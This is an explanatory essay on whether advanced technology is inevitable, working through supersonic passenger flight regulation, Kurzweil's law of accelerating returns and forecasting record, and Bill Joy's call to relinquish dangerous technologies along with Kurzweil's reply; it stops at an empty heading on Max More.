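# Is Advanced Technology Inevitable? Economic Competition, Foresight and the Steering of Technological Change

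## What it means to call a technology inevitable

To call a technology inevitable is to claim that it will come whatever anyone decides, or at least that nobody can hold it off for long. Karl Marx opened the modern phase of this old argument when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Scholars have disagreed ever since about whether technology follows a course of its own. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that competition would lead firms and nations to build machines more intelligent than humans. Others answer that societies have delayed, refused and redirected technologies before and can do so again.

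Part of the trouble is the word. Someone who calls a technology inevitable may be making any of five claims:

- that someone will invent it at some time;
- that it will exist by a certain date;
- that it will arrive in a certain form, with one design and not another;
- that people will use it widely;
- that it will have certain social effects.

These five claims differ in strength. A correct claim about the date implies that the technology will be invented, but a person can be sure that a machine will exist one day without knowing when. Wide use also requires invention, but many working machines find no buyers. Social effects usually depend on both the form of a technology and the number of people who use it, so a forecast of effects includes the uncertainty in the forecasts of form and use. Proof that nobody could ever build the technology would refute all five claims, whereas proof that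 nobody will buy it would not refute the claims about invention, date and form. People often argue for one of these claims and then assume another, most commonly by showing that a device is bound to be invented and concluding that society must adapt to it.

### Conditions and delays

When people call a technology inevitable, they almost always mean that it is inevitable under certain conditions. Conditional inevitability is the claim that a technology will come as long as a stated condition, such as economic competition, continues to hold. An unconditional claim is stronger because it would have to hold through any war, ban or collapse of the economy that pays for research.

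A person can be nearly certain of a conditional claim and still doubt that the technology will come. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 95 percent chance of arriving if competition lasts and a 20 percent chance if it ends, and that the odds of competition lasting are even. The overall chance is then 57.5 percent, which is far from inevitable. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can change the condition. If governments could end the competition by agreement, the conditional claim would give them no reason to give up; if anything, it would show them what to change. The condition must also be defined independently of the result, because "it will come unless something stops it" is true of every technology and so is uninformative.

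Believing that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people think it does, and their belief has consequences. For example, a government that expects a ban to fail will probably not pass one, and the technology then arrives partly because officials expected it to.

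Delaying a technology is also different from forgoing it. Restraint, meaning any deliberate delay, limit or refusal of a technology that someone had reason to want, covers both. A delay can disprove a claim about when a technology will arrive, but not the claim that it will eventually be invented. Forgoing a technology means giving it up for good, which requires each later generation to keep refusing it, since any of them could reopen the matter. At any given moment, then, a forgone technology looks the same as a delayed one. Fifty years without a technology therefore do not prove that a society can refuse it forever. If the technology returns in the fifty-first year, the refusal may still have achieved something, because half a century is a long time and the technology that returns may differ from the one people refused.

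### Technological determinism and its opposite

Many claims of inevitability rest on technological determinism, a family of views holding that technology develops by its own logic, or that it shapes society more than society shapes it. The first view concerns a technology's invention, date and form, while the second concerns its social effects, and someone may hold either without the other. The term is used mostly by critics, often to dismiss a position that few people hold in its pure form.

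In an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), the political scientist Bruce Bimber found that writers were using "technological determinism" for three separate ideas. In the normative sense, a society has let engineers' standards, such as efficiency and productivity, replace its political and moral judgement. In the "nomological", or law-like, sense, the present state of technology and the laws of nature together permit only one future, whatever people want. The third sense refers to unintended consequences, the effects of technology that nobody planned or foresaw.

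Bimber counted only the law-like account as technological determinism, because he took both words literally. To qualify, an account must hold that earlier conditions and laws determine what happens next, so that human choice cannot alter it, and that technology is what does the determining. The normative account fails because it places the cause in people's values, and a society that adopted efficiency as its standard could later drop it. The unintended consequences account fails too, because an outcome that nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable, and laws and wars have unforeseen results just as machines do. According to a brief review with the same title as the volume, *Does Technology Drive History?*, a classic essay by the economist Robert Heilbroner represents the law-like account. Bimber tested that account on the long dispute over whether Marx was a technological determinist,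 and concluded that any theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible.

Those who expect a technology because firms or states are competing for it appeal to a fact about people and their institutions. Bimber's strict definitions do not count them as technological determinists, so refuting determinism in his sense does not refute their argument for inevitability.

The opposite view is the social construction of technology, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out in the 1980s. They argue that different social groups see different things in the same object, and that a design wins because the groups that matter come to agree on it, so it need not have been the best design. Their best-known example is the bicycle. Athletic young men enjoyed the high-wheeled machine for its speed and danger, while other riders saw only the danger, and the low-wheeled "safety"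 model became the normal bicycle as that disagreement ended. Philip Brey's guide, *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, distinguishes a strong version of the approach from a mild one. Strong constructivists refuse to explain a technology's success by its own properties, while mild constructivists allow those properties a role but hold that social choices shape innovation at every stage. According to Smith, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally lean towards the constructivist side, regarding technologies as social products that democracies can control.

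The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that determinists and constructivists may each be right, at different scales of analysis. Someone who follows one design team for five years will see quarrels, accidents and choices that could have gone otherwise, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries may see a much narrower range of outcomes. Dafoe attributes this narrowing to military and economic competition, which limits what can survive. If that is correct, people have the most influence over when a technology arrives and what form it takes, and the least over whether it is invented and widely used. It also matters how long the long run is, because a pattern that holds over three centuries is little help to a government making a decision this decade.

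### Supersonic passenger flight

Supersonic flight has a record long enough to test all five claims. An aircraft that flies faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes in the air. The waves merge into shock waves that spread behind the aircraft in a cone, and people on the ground hear them as a sonic boom. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* explains that the boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, not just at the point where it passes the speed of sound, over a strip of ground that one physicist in 1970 put at 40 to 60 miles wide.

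Chuck Yeager first flew faster than sound in October 1947. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build the airliner Concorde, the Soviet Union soon began work on its Tupolev Tu-144, and in 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to a bigger and faster rival. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft in 1971, but Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in January 1976. A believer in inevitability would expect a supersonic airliner to arrive even after one country dropped out. But governments sponsored all of these programmes, in open rivalry with one another, so the episode supports only a conditional claim about invention and is little evidence of what private companies would have built without government backing.

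Claims about the date were much less accurate. Anyone who predicted in 1966, when Boeing won the American contract, that passengers would soon cross the United States at supersonic speed was wrong, and sixty years later passengers still do not. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the country without special authorization.

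The people involved disagreed about whether this was a delay or a refusal. William Shurcliff, the physicist behind the 40-to-60-mile estimate, had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 to end the American programme altogether. "We all believe in progress," he told a student newspaper, "but some things just aren't progress." The regulator chose a delay that could later be lifted. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts the agency's reasoning in 1973. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency prohibited the speed that causes booms. It also stated that speed as such was not its target and that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might one day be possible.

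Supersonic passenger aircraft never came into wide use. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, flew Concorde, mostly over oceans, and they ended the service in 2003. No airline has offered supersonic passenger flights since. It is hard to say how much of this the American ban explains. The ban certainly closed off the overland routes, but economists had doubted before it that the American aircraft would ever pay for itself, and Popular Science argues that supersonic flight is still as expensive and as harmful to the environment as it was. If the United States lifts the ban and airlines still do not buy supersonic aircraft, that will be decent evidence that money limited their use more than the ban did.

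The ban on overland supersonic flight may indeed be repealed. A June 2025 executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, directed the FAA to repeal it. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline as December 3, 2025, which the FAA missed. The agency published a proposed rule on July 2, 2026, and took comments until August 17. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reported that environmental and noise groups were already signalling opposition. The ban remains in force until the agency issues a final rule, and in November 2026 La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'avion supersonique silencieux X-59 de la NASA relie l'Alabama à la Floride* (2026) still described commercial supersonic flight over American land as prohibited.

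The proposal most directly affects the form supersonic flight could take. The FAA would regulate the sonic boom instead of speed. An operator could fly faster than sound over land once the agency had found that the boom's pressure at the surface would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science gives about 0.014 pounds per square inch for an airliner like Concorde, or about 2 pounds per square foot. That is roughly eighteen times the proposed limit, so such airliners would still be barred from flying supersonic over land.

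Engineers have two ways to reduce the sonic boom heard on the ground. In Mach cutoff, the pilot chooses a speed and altitude at which, in the right weather, the atmosphere bends the shock waves away before they reach the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025. NASA's experimental X-59, which first flew in October 2025, instead has a long, thin shape that weakens the shock waves, so that people below should hear a soft thud. The FAA proposal would allow Mach cutoff but would not permit flights like those planned for the X-59 if their booms exceeded the limit, because the agency thinks the shaping method needs more research. The agency also does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification of an aircraft design under this rule alone, since it has yet to set noise standards for take-off and landing. The executive order calls for final noise standards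 by June 2027. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, does not expect to finish its own standard for low-boom flight before 2031.

It is hard to tell whether the ban produced the quieter designs, since engineers had their own reasons to reduce booms, but it did determine which designs could have a market over land. A supersonic airliner that enters American service in the 2030s would be broadly the same invention as Concorde, except for the loudness of its sonic boom, which people had fought over.

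The boldest forecasts were about social effects. In the 1960s the Swedish scientist Bo Lundberg warned that sonic booms could strike hundreds of millions of people every day. This didn't happen because Congress cancelled one supersonic airliner and the FAA restricted another, which two airlines flew mainly over water. Lundberg may well have been right about a world full of supersonic airliners, but that world never came about. His opponents predicted that people would get used to the noise, and in 1964 the FAA tested this in Oklahoma City. For six months aircraft produced eight booms a day over the city, starting at seven in the morning. Residents made more than 12,000 calls, most of them complaints, and filed more than 5,000 claims for damage. In a University of Chicago survey, the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent over the trial, and the share who said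 they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent. The FAA cited the 73 percent as vindication, even though people were getting less used to the booms as the months went by.

The current forecast is that supersonic aircraft will shorten journeys without a sonic boom. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), the FAA promises that the new aircraft will "drastically reduce travel times". NASA plans to use the X-59 to test how people on the ground respond to the softer sound, and the FAA issued its proposal before any such tests.

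## Kurzweil's argument that competition will produce intelligent machines

Kurzweil expects intelligent machines to come from companies that sell slightly better products each year to customers who want them, unlike the supersonic airliners, which governments paid for and hardly any airline wanted. He began founding such companies in 1974, and their products included a reading machine for the blind, a synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano, and software that turned speech into text. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet before the end of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil (2001) set out the economics and mathematics behind this forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

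He never numbers the steps of his argument, but they come to this:

1. Each technological advance helps people to make the next one, so progress speeds up.
2. Customers pay more for more intelligent products, so even a small gain in intelligence is profitable.
3. Firms and nations that pass up these gains lose to those that take them.
4. Someone will therefore take each small step towards more intelligent machines, because each step pays for itself.
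5. Together, these steps lead to machines that match human intelligence and then exceed it.

Kurzweil claims that each advance speeds up the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. For instance, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so a better computer helps them produce the next one sooner. He applies the law to all technology and even to biological evolution. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody has a unit for progress in general.

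Computing is easier to measure. Kurzweil took 49 well-known calculators and computers from throughout the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. That number rose through five kinds of machinery, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each kind improved quickly, then slowed as it neared its limits, and another replaced it. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of the five. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

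Kurzweil's evidence about customers and rivals comes from his own speech-recognition company. Whenever it released a slightly more intelligent version of its software, sales rose. It could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the current version's price, and it could not even give away the version before that. The three main surviving companies in the market stayed very close in quality, while others that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business. He calls this pressure the economic imperative and believes it applies to every product "from bread makers to cars".

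The bread maker example is decent evidence that companies in one market had to keep improving their products, but it doesn't support the claim about every product. Concorde was twice as fast as its rivals, but only two airlines bought it, because passengers and airlines also cared about cost and noise. Competition may well favor intelligence more reliably than speed, since intelligence is useful in almost any kind of work, but that is a different argument from the one about bread makers. Kurzweil offers even less evidence about nations. He writes that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations", but gives no example of a nation that tried it.

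Kurzweil's argument requires only that each company want to make next year's product, even if nobody wants a machine more intelligent than people. He opens his discussion of the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, with a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski describes a similar drift among the users of machines, who let the machines make more and more decisions because they decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil rejects Kaczynski's remedy, a return to nature, but agrees that a society can end up in a situation that nobody chose.

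This argument requires every step toward human-level intelligence to be profitable. If progress required twenty years of costly research with nothing to sell, companies that thought only about next year's product would stop there. Kurzweil points to the tens of thousands of projects that were already improving intelligent machines in small ways. These projects show that the next steps were profitable in 2001, but not that all the later ones would be.

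### What would stop it

In the prologue to his book, Kurzweil calls the emergence of machines that rival human thought "gradual, yet inevitable". In the later essay, he writes that to stop this progression we "would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". He is therefore claiming that such machines are inevitable as long as economic competition continues. He denies that he is appealing to destiny, and says he bases his projections on the forces that make technology grow, mainly the economic imperative.

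Kurzweil makes a broader version of the argument in his 1999 book. According to *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, a 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor, he wrote that nobody could stop computer technology without "repealing basic realities of economic competition" and human curiosity. He added that people would never resist the benefits. If curiosity and the wish for better health are enough to keep research going, ending competition would slow the development of intelligent machines but not stop it. This version is harder to refute but vaguer, because Kurzweil does not say how quickly curiosity alone would produce such machines.

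Kurzweil does not make another exception for a society that foresees the machines and acts to stop them, whether in the prologue, in his pages on the Luddites or in the 2001 essay. He argues that the Luddite movement will probably do no better in the new century than in the past two, because it lacks "a viable alternative agenda", and "for better or worse, we're stuck with technology". In answer to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for giving up some dangerous technologies altogether, he accepts a ban on particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, along with regulation and technical defences. These measures would make the technology safer, but he does not expect them to prevent its arrival.

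Stopping the development of more intelligent machines would probably not require repealing capitalism. Governments often end competition over one product and leave the rest of the market alone. When the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, the ban covered every airline, so none that obeyed lost passengers to a faster rival on those routes. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on open competition to build more intelligent machines, which is a much narrower condition than capitalism.

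Kurzweil replies that bans on whole fields only drive the work underground, where the least responsible people carry it on. He adds that nanotechnology, for example, consists of many separate projects with different aims. For AI, this reply was stronger in 2001 than it is now. A handful of companies with enormous data centres build the most capable systems of 2026, and a government can find a data centre more easily than a programmer with a desktop computer. But one country's ban does not bind another, and cheaper hardware may eventually put the same abilities within reach of many more people.

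### The equations

Kurzweil's essay includes a short mathematical model of computing. It has three quantities to begin with. *V* is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a fixed cost. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and *t* is time. The model starts from two assumptions:

V = C₁ × W

W = C₂ × ∫₀ᵗ V dt

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and the constant C₁ is how much power each unit of knowledge provides. Kurzweil considers this assumption cautious because inventions often multiply one another's effects. In the second equation, knowledge is the running total of all the computing power people have had so far, multiplied by C₂, which is how much knowledge each unit of power adds. So knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available at the time.

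Substituting one equation into the other makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to knowledge itself, which is the definition of exponential growth:

V = V₀ × e^(C₁C₂t)

Here V₀ is the initial computing power. (The second equation strictly begins with no knowledge, from which nothing could grow, so one has to add a starting stock.) Kurzweil writes the same curve with different constants, as V = Ca × Cb^(Cc × t). Computing power doubles at fixed intervals.

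The record did not look like that. By Kurzweil's count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000. To account for the acceleration he adds *N*, the amount that people spend on computation:

N = C₄^(C₅ × t)

W = C₂ × ∫₀ᵗ (N × V) dt

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the power of each machine multiplied by the spending on machines. C₄ and C₅ set how fast the spending rises. The solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

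V = V₀ × e^(k × (C₄^(C₅t) − 1)), where k = C₁C₂ / (C₅ × ln C₄)

Kurzweil instead prints V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t) and mistakenly calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so his formula reduces to Ca × Cb^(CcCd × t²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas a double exponential's growth rate rises by the same percentage. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly.

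He also gives a curve that he fitted to the machines of the twentieth century:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years to a little over fourteen months. The formula is a useful summary of the data, but Kurzweil chose its numbers to match the record, so the fit is not separate evidence that knowledge and spending caused the growth in the way he describes.

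The equation for spending is the important one for the question of inevitability, and Kurzweil does not derive it. In it, spending (*N*) depends only on time, and none of his equations has a term for profits, rival firms, investors' doubts or laws. He argues in words that people put more money into computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and notes that American venture capital investment in high technology rose from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999. But venture investment fell steeply when the internet boom ended, soon after he wrote.

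If people hold spending (*N*) constant, the acceleration disappears and computing power grows at a steady exponential rate. If they cut it to zero, knowledge stops growing. The outcome therefore depends on how much people choose to spend. The model cannot show that society has no choice, because Kurzweil assumed what people would choose when he specified *N*. The economic imperative would have to show that nobody can hold spending down, which is a claim about how firms and governments behave.

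### Objections to the extrapolation

Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He accepts that a computer of that speed would not automatically think like a person, and calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" because the machine would also need the right software. To create that software, he suggests that engineers could train large networks of simulated neurons to read, or scan a human brain in detail and copy its design, which he considers the most compelling route.

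Kurzweil has a good answer to the objection that he has underestimated the brain's computing power. Because computing grows so fast, an error of a factor of a thousand would delay the hardware by only about nine years, and an error of a factor of a billion by about 24. This answer would not help if programmers were missing an idea, because nobody can say how many years of cheaper computers would make up for its absence.

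Kurzweil reports that chess computers gained about 45 rating points a year until one beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone could extrapolate chess skill directly from those ratings. General intelligence had no such rating in 1999, so Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing and assumed that skill would follow.

His best evidence that software improves too is again speech recognition. Between 1985 and 2000 the price of a typical program fell from $5,000 to $50, while its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. Accuracy, which matters most to the user, went from "poor" to "good", and that is hard to call exponential. Still, later events have supported Kurzweil on this point. Much of the progress in AI since about 2020 has come from training larger neural networks on more text with more computing power, and many critics had not expected more computing power to help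 so much.

Another objection is that Moore's law was partly a plan. In 2001 Randy Isaac, a research head at IBM, described it as "a set of industry expectations and goals". A new generation of chips needs new materials, manufacturing equipment and design software, which come from different companies and must all be ready at the same time. If these companies all expect the next doubling in two years, they prepare for it, which helps make it happen. Kurzweil (2005) gives this objection its own heading in *The Singularity Is Near*, "Moore's Law: Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?"

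Kurzweil replies in the 2001 essay that the trend began before the plan, since computing was already getting cheaper at an accelerating rate decades before anyone made an integrated circuit. This is a fair point against the view that the plan explains the whole century, although he picked the 49 machines himself, and famous machines tend to be the ones that did well. But the older trend does not show how fast chips would have improved after the 1970s without a shared schedule. If the schedule mattered, chipmakers had some choice about the pace, but only as a group. A company that slowed down alone would have lost its customers, as the economic imperative implies.

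The third difficulty is that research may get harder as it goes on. In a reader's comment on the economics website Econlib (2005), Barkley Rosser pointed out that the number of patents had been rising faster and faster for decades while productivity growth had changed little, as one would expect if each extra piece of research yielded less. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the effect of such diminishing returns on Kurzweil's equations is easy to work out. Suppose that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of existing knowledge, rather than to all of it. With steady spending, computing power then grows only with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Exponential growth is still possible, but only if spending also keeps growing exponentially, so weaker returns make progress depend more on whether people go on paying for research.

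Kurzweil replies that technology will not run out of resources the way a rabbit population runs out of food, since each stage supplies better tools for the next and human ingenuity keeps producing new options. This restates the law, and the evidence for it outside computing is poor. The economist Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, worked out what the law would mean for American workers. If productivity growth doubled every decade along with innovation, it would rise from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the next and 14 percent in the one after that, and average income would pass $250,000 by 2025. Instead, American productivity growth fell after 2005 and has averaged well below 3 percent a year since. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that official statistics miss improvements in quality, but he put the error at about one percentage point a year, far too small to close the gap.

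### The forecasting record

Kurzweil made hundreds of forecasts, many of them with dates. The ones below come from the 1999 book and the 2001 essay.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches his estimate of the brain's speed | 2010 | About two years late |
| $1,000 buys the same speed | 2019 to 2023 | Late; home computers of 2023 fell well short |
| Most routine business transactions take place between a person and a "virtual personality" | 2009 | Wrong |
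| Glasses and contact lenses project images onto the retina, and computers disappear as separate objects | 2010 | Wrong |
| Computers can read and understand written documents | By about 2020 | Roughly right |
| People begin relationships with automated companions and teachers | 2019 | Roughly right, a few years early |
| Share prices triple as investors grasp exponential growth | "Next several years" after 2001 | Wrong; American share prices fell in 2001 and 2002 |
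| Machines reach human-level intelligence | 2029 | Open |

The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, credits him with forecasting a computer's victory at chess to within a year, and finds that many of his long-range claims about computing power "have landed on dimes". That is generous to his forecasts of the price of brain-speed hardware, which were too early even after he revised them. But they were only off by years, and in 1999 many people thought his forecasts absurd. He did worst on the economy and on how people would use computers, both of which depend on habits, prices and institutions as well as chip speed.

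He was also partly wrong about the form of the technology. He expected that by about 2030 tiny robots in the bloodstream would scan the brain from inside, and that engineers would use the results to build intelligent machines. Developers instead built today's systems by training neural networks on enormous quantities of text, which he had mentioned as a possible route but not the best one. His forecast that machines would read all the world's literature has held up better.

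Kurzweil's publisher traces the 2029 forecast to his books of 1999 and 2005. Kurzweil repeated the date in 2024, along with 2045 for the Singularity, when he expects people to merge with machines and extend their minds many millions of times over. According to The New Republic, he now thinks his forecast about the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, was too cautious, because an AI system of 2024 had to hide some of its knowledge to seem human. His point about the test is reasonable, but passing for a person in conversation is a narrower achievement than matching people at everything they do. In October 2026 the best AI systems can solve research problems in mathematics and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person many hours. They still make mistakes that a competent person would not, and specialists disagree about whether human-level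 intelligence is a few years away or several decades.

### What a correct forecast would show

If a machine does reach human-level intelligence in 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the date thirty years in advance, and his method will deserve more trust than most people gave it. But a correct prediction would not show that nobody could have prevented the machine. A railway timetable predicts the arrival of trains quite well, but only because the staff come to work and run them. Similarly, a forecaster can correctly predict that people will keep paying for research even though they are free to stop.

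We can learn whether people could have stopped AI research only from cases in which they tried. For most of the period since 1999 there were no such cases, because no major government seriously tried to halt it. Kurzweil's successful predictions for those years are therefore evidence about what happens when nobody intervenes.

His forecasts may also have helped bring about the events they predicted. According to The New Republic, he began tracking computing trends so that his own inventions would be ready when the hardware was. Other inventors and investors could use his dates in the same way, and his books were widely read. No one knows how much difference this made, but it means that the events are not fully independent of the forecasts.

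If Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 fails, that would count only against his date. A better test of his argument is whether a society can hold back these machines for several generations while keeping its markets and its economic rivals. If one did, that would refute his claim that only the repeal of capitalism could stop them.

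## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and the replies

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed enough of Kurzweil's forecast to want people to prevent it. He met Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998 and got part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Until then he had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) accepted that engineers might build such robots by 2030 and argued that society should hold back from building them.

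Joy called this relinquishment, deliberately giving up the development of a technology. Relinquishment can be broad, covering a whole field such as nanotechnology, or fine-grained, covering one dangerous design. Much of the debate that followed was about which kind would work.

### Why Joy feared these technologies more than the bomb

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds materials and machines on the scale of atoms. He thought these technologies differed from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, so one engineered microbe or microscopic robot could become billions. He took his worst case from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria" tough enough to outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists call this the gray goo problem,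 and a laboratory accident would be enough to cause it.

Joy also expected these technologies to be far easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon required scarce materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause destruction on a scale that only states could once cause. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies to sell medicines and cheaper goods. Competition would therefore push the work along, and inspectors would struggle to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

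Joy thought engineers would quite probably learn within twenty years to make assemblers, machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule. Twenty-six years later, nobody has made one. That counts against his urgency about nanotechnology, but much less against his fears about biology, because microbes already copy themselves.

Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment and rejected both. People could move into space, but most would stay behind, and those who left might take their problems along. Or engineers could build defences, such as the protective nanomachines that Drexler proposed as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that an immune system can attack the body it protects. The remaining option was to limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

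Joy never listed the technologies he wanted given up. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and he wrote of giving up "certain" technologies within the three fields, so he can't have wanted to end all genetic engineering. But he also proposed limiting knowledge, which restricts much more than limiting products does, and his critics took him to want whole fields closed. The essay supports either reading, which is a weakness because no government can ban "the technologies that are too dangerous" without deciding which ones they are.

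### The example of the atomic scientists

Joy cited the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a warning from history. Fear that Hitler would get the bomb first had driven Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work at Los Alamos. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of his colleagues thought that perhaps they should stop. Oppenheimer wanted to continue, arguing that the new United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange and suspected that the project had too much momentum to stop, with the first test about two months away.

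The physicists went ahead with the Trinity test even though an early calculation had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Many of them were horrified by Hiroshima and felt that nobody should drop another bomb, but the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. Oppenheimer then helped draft a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. It became the Baruch Plan, which the United Nations received in June 1946 but never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

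Joy concluded that scientists have to think about consequences before a project gathers speed, and that they bear personal responsibility for what they build. He wanted them to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He also wanted inspections on a scale no treaty had attempted, and admitted that these would reduce privacy and the protection of trade secrets.

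The story is good evidence that a project can outlive its original purpose, but weaker evidence that individual refusals would have prevented the arms race, because the Soviet Union had begun its own bomb programme during the war. Joy's more hopeful example was the United States government's decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. It had realized that once it had done the hard work of creating them, poorer and more reckless groups could easily copy them.

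### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000) replied in October with *Promise and Peril*. He shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. The two men disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil considered it neither desirable nor feasible to renounce all technology, as Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted. Kurzweil also rejected giving up an entire field such as nanotechnology, and accepted bans only on particular designs.

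Besides the economic imperative, Kurzweil had three arguments against the broader kinds of relinquishment. The first was that people would lose the benefits of the technologies they gave up. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might one day misuse the methods. The messenger-RNA vaccines against Covid-19 have since strengthened this argument. They reach human cells inside fatty particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, and a strict ban on nanotechnology in 2000 could well have stopped people from developing the vaccines.

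Still, the argument shows only that a broad ban would sacrifice large benefits, and whether that would be justified depends on the danger. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent. Even losing many good medicines might be justified if giving up a field removed most of a risk that large, but most people would probably prefer the medicines if it removed only a thousandth of a percentage point. Neither Joy nor Kurzweil had a way to calculate how much giving up a field would reduce the risk.

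Kurzweil's second argument was that technologies are too entangled to separate. He supported it with a long quotation from Kaczynski, whom he at first called only "one observer". Kaczynski had written that medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. He concluded that people should discard all of it, and his bombs killed three people. Kurzweil condemned the violence. He agreed that the benefits and dangers come together, but drew the opposite conclusion because he believed that the benefits are greater.

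Taken literally, this argument would also defeat Kurzweil's own proposals, since nobody could remove even a single dangerous design. He must mean the milder claim that whole fields depend on one another, while many individual designs have little depending on them. That is plausible, since hospitals, for example, don't need robots that can copy themselves in the wild. If so, entanglement is a matter of degree, and anyone who proposes a ban has to find out how much useful work relies on what would be banned.

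His third argument was the one about research going underground, where he thought terrorists would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

### What Kurzweil was willing to give up

Kurzweil endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, the organization Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not develop any physical device that can replicate in a natural environment. He also favoured a ban on replicating devices that carry their own instructions for replication. Under the "broadcast architecture" proposed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each device would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server every time it made a copy, so shutting down the server would stop the copying. A living cell can't work this way because it carries its own DNA, and Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect.

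The broadcast architecture would guard against accidents by its users, but it would do little against someone who deliberately built a device with the instructions inside. Kurzweil therefore also wanted regulation, surveillance by law enforcement and technical defences. He cited computer viruses as evidence that such defences could work. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated the damage at less than a tenth of one percent of the networks' benefit. He added that society would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill. Perhaps it would, but programmers improved their defences by suffering thousands of attacks and repairing the machines afterwards, and nobody could learn that way from a replicator whose first escape was irreversible.

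### Max More: utopian or coercive

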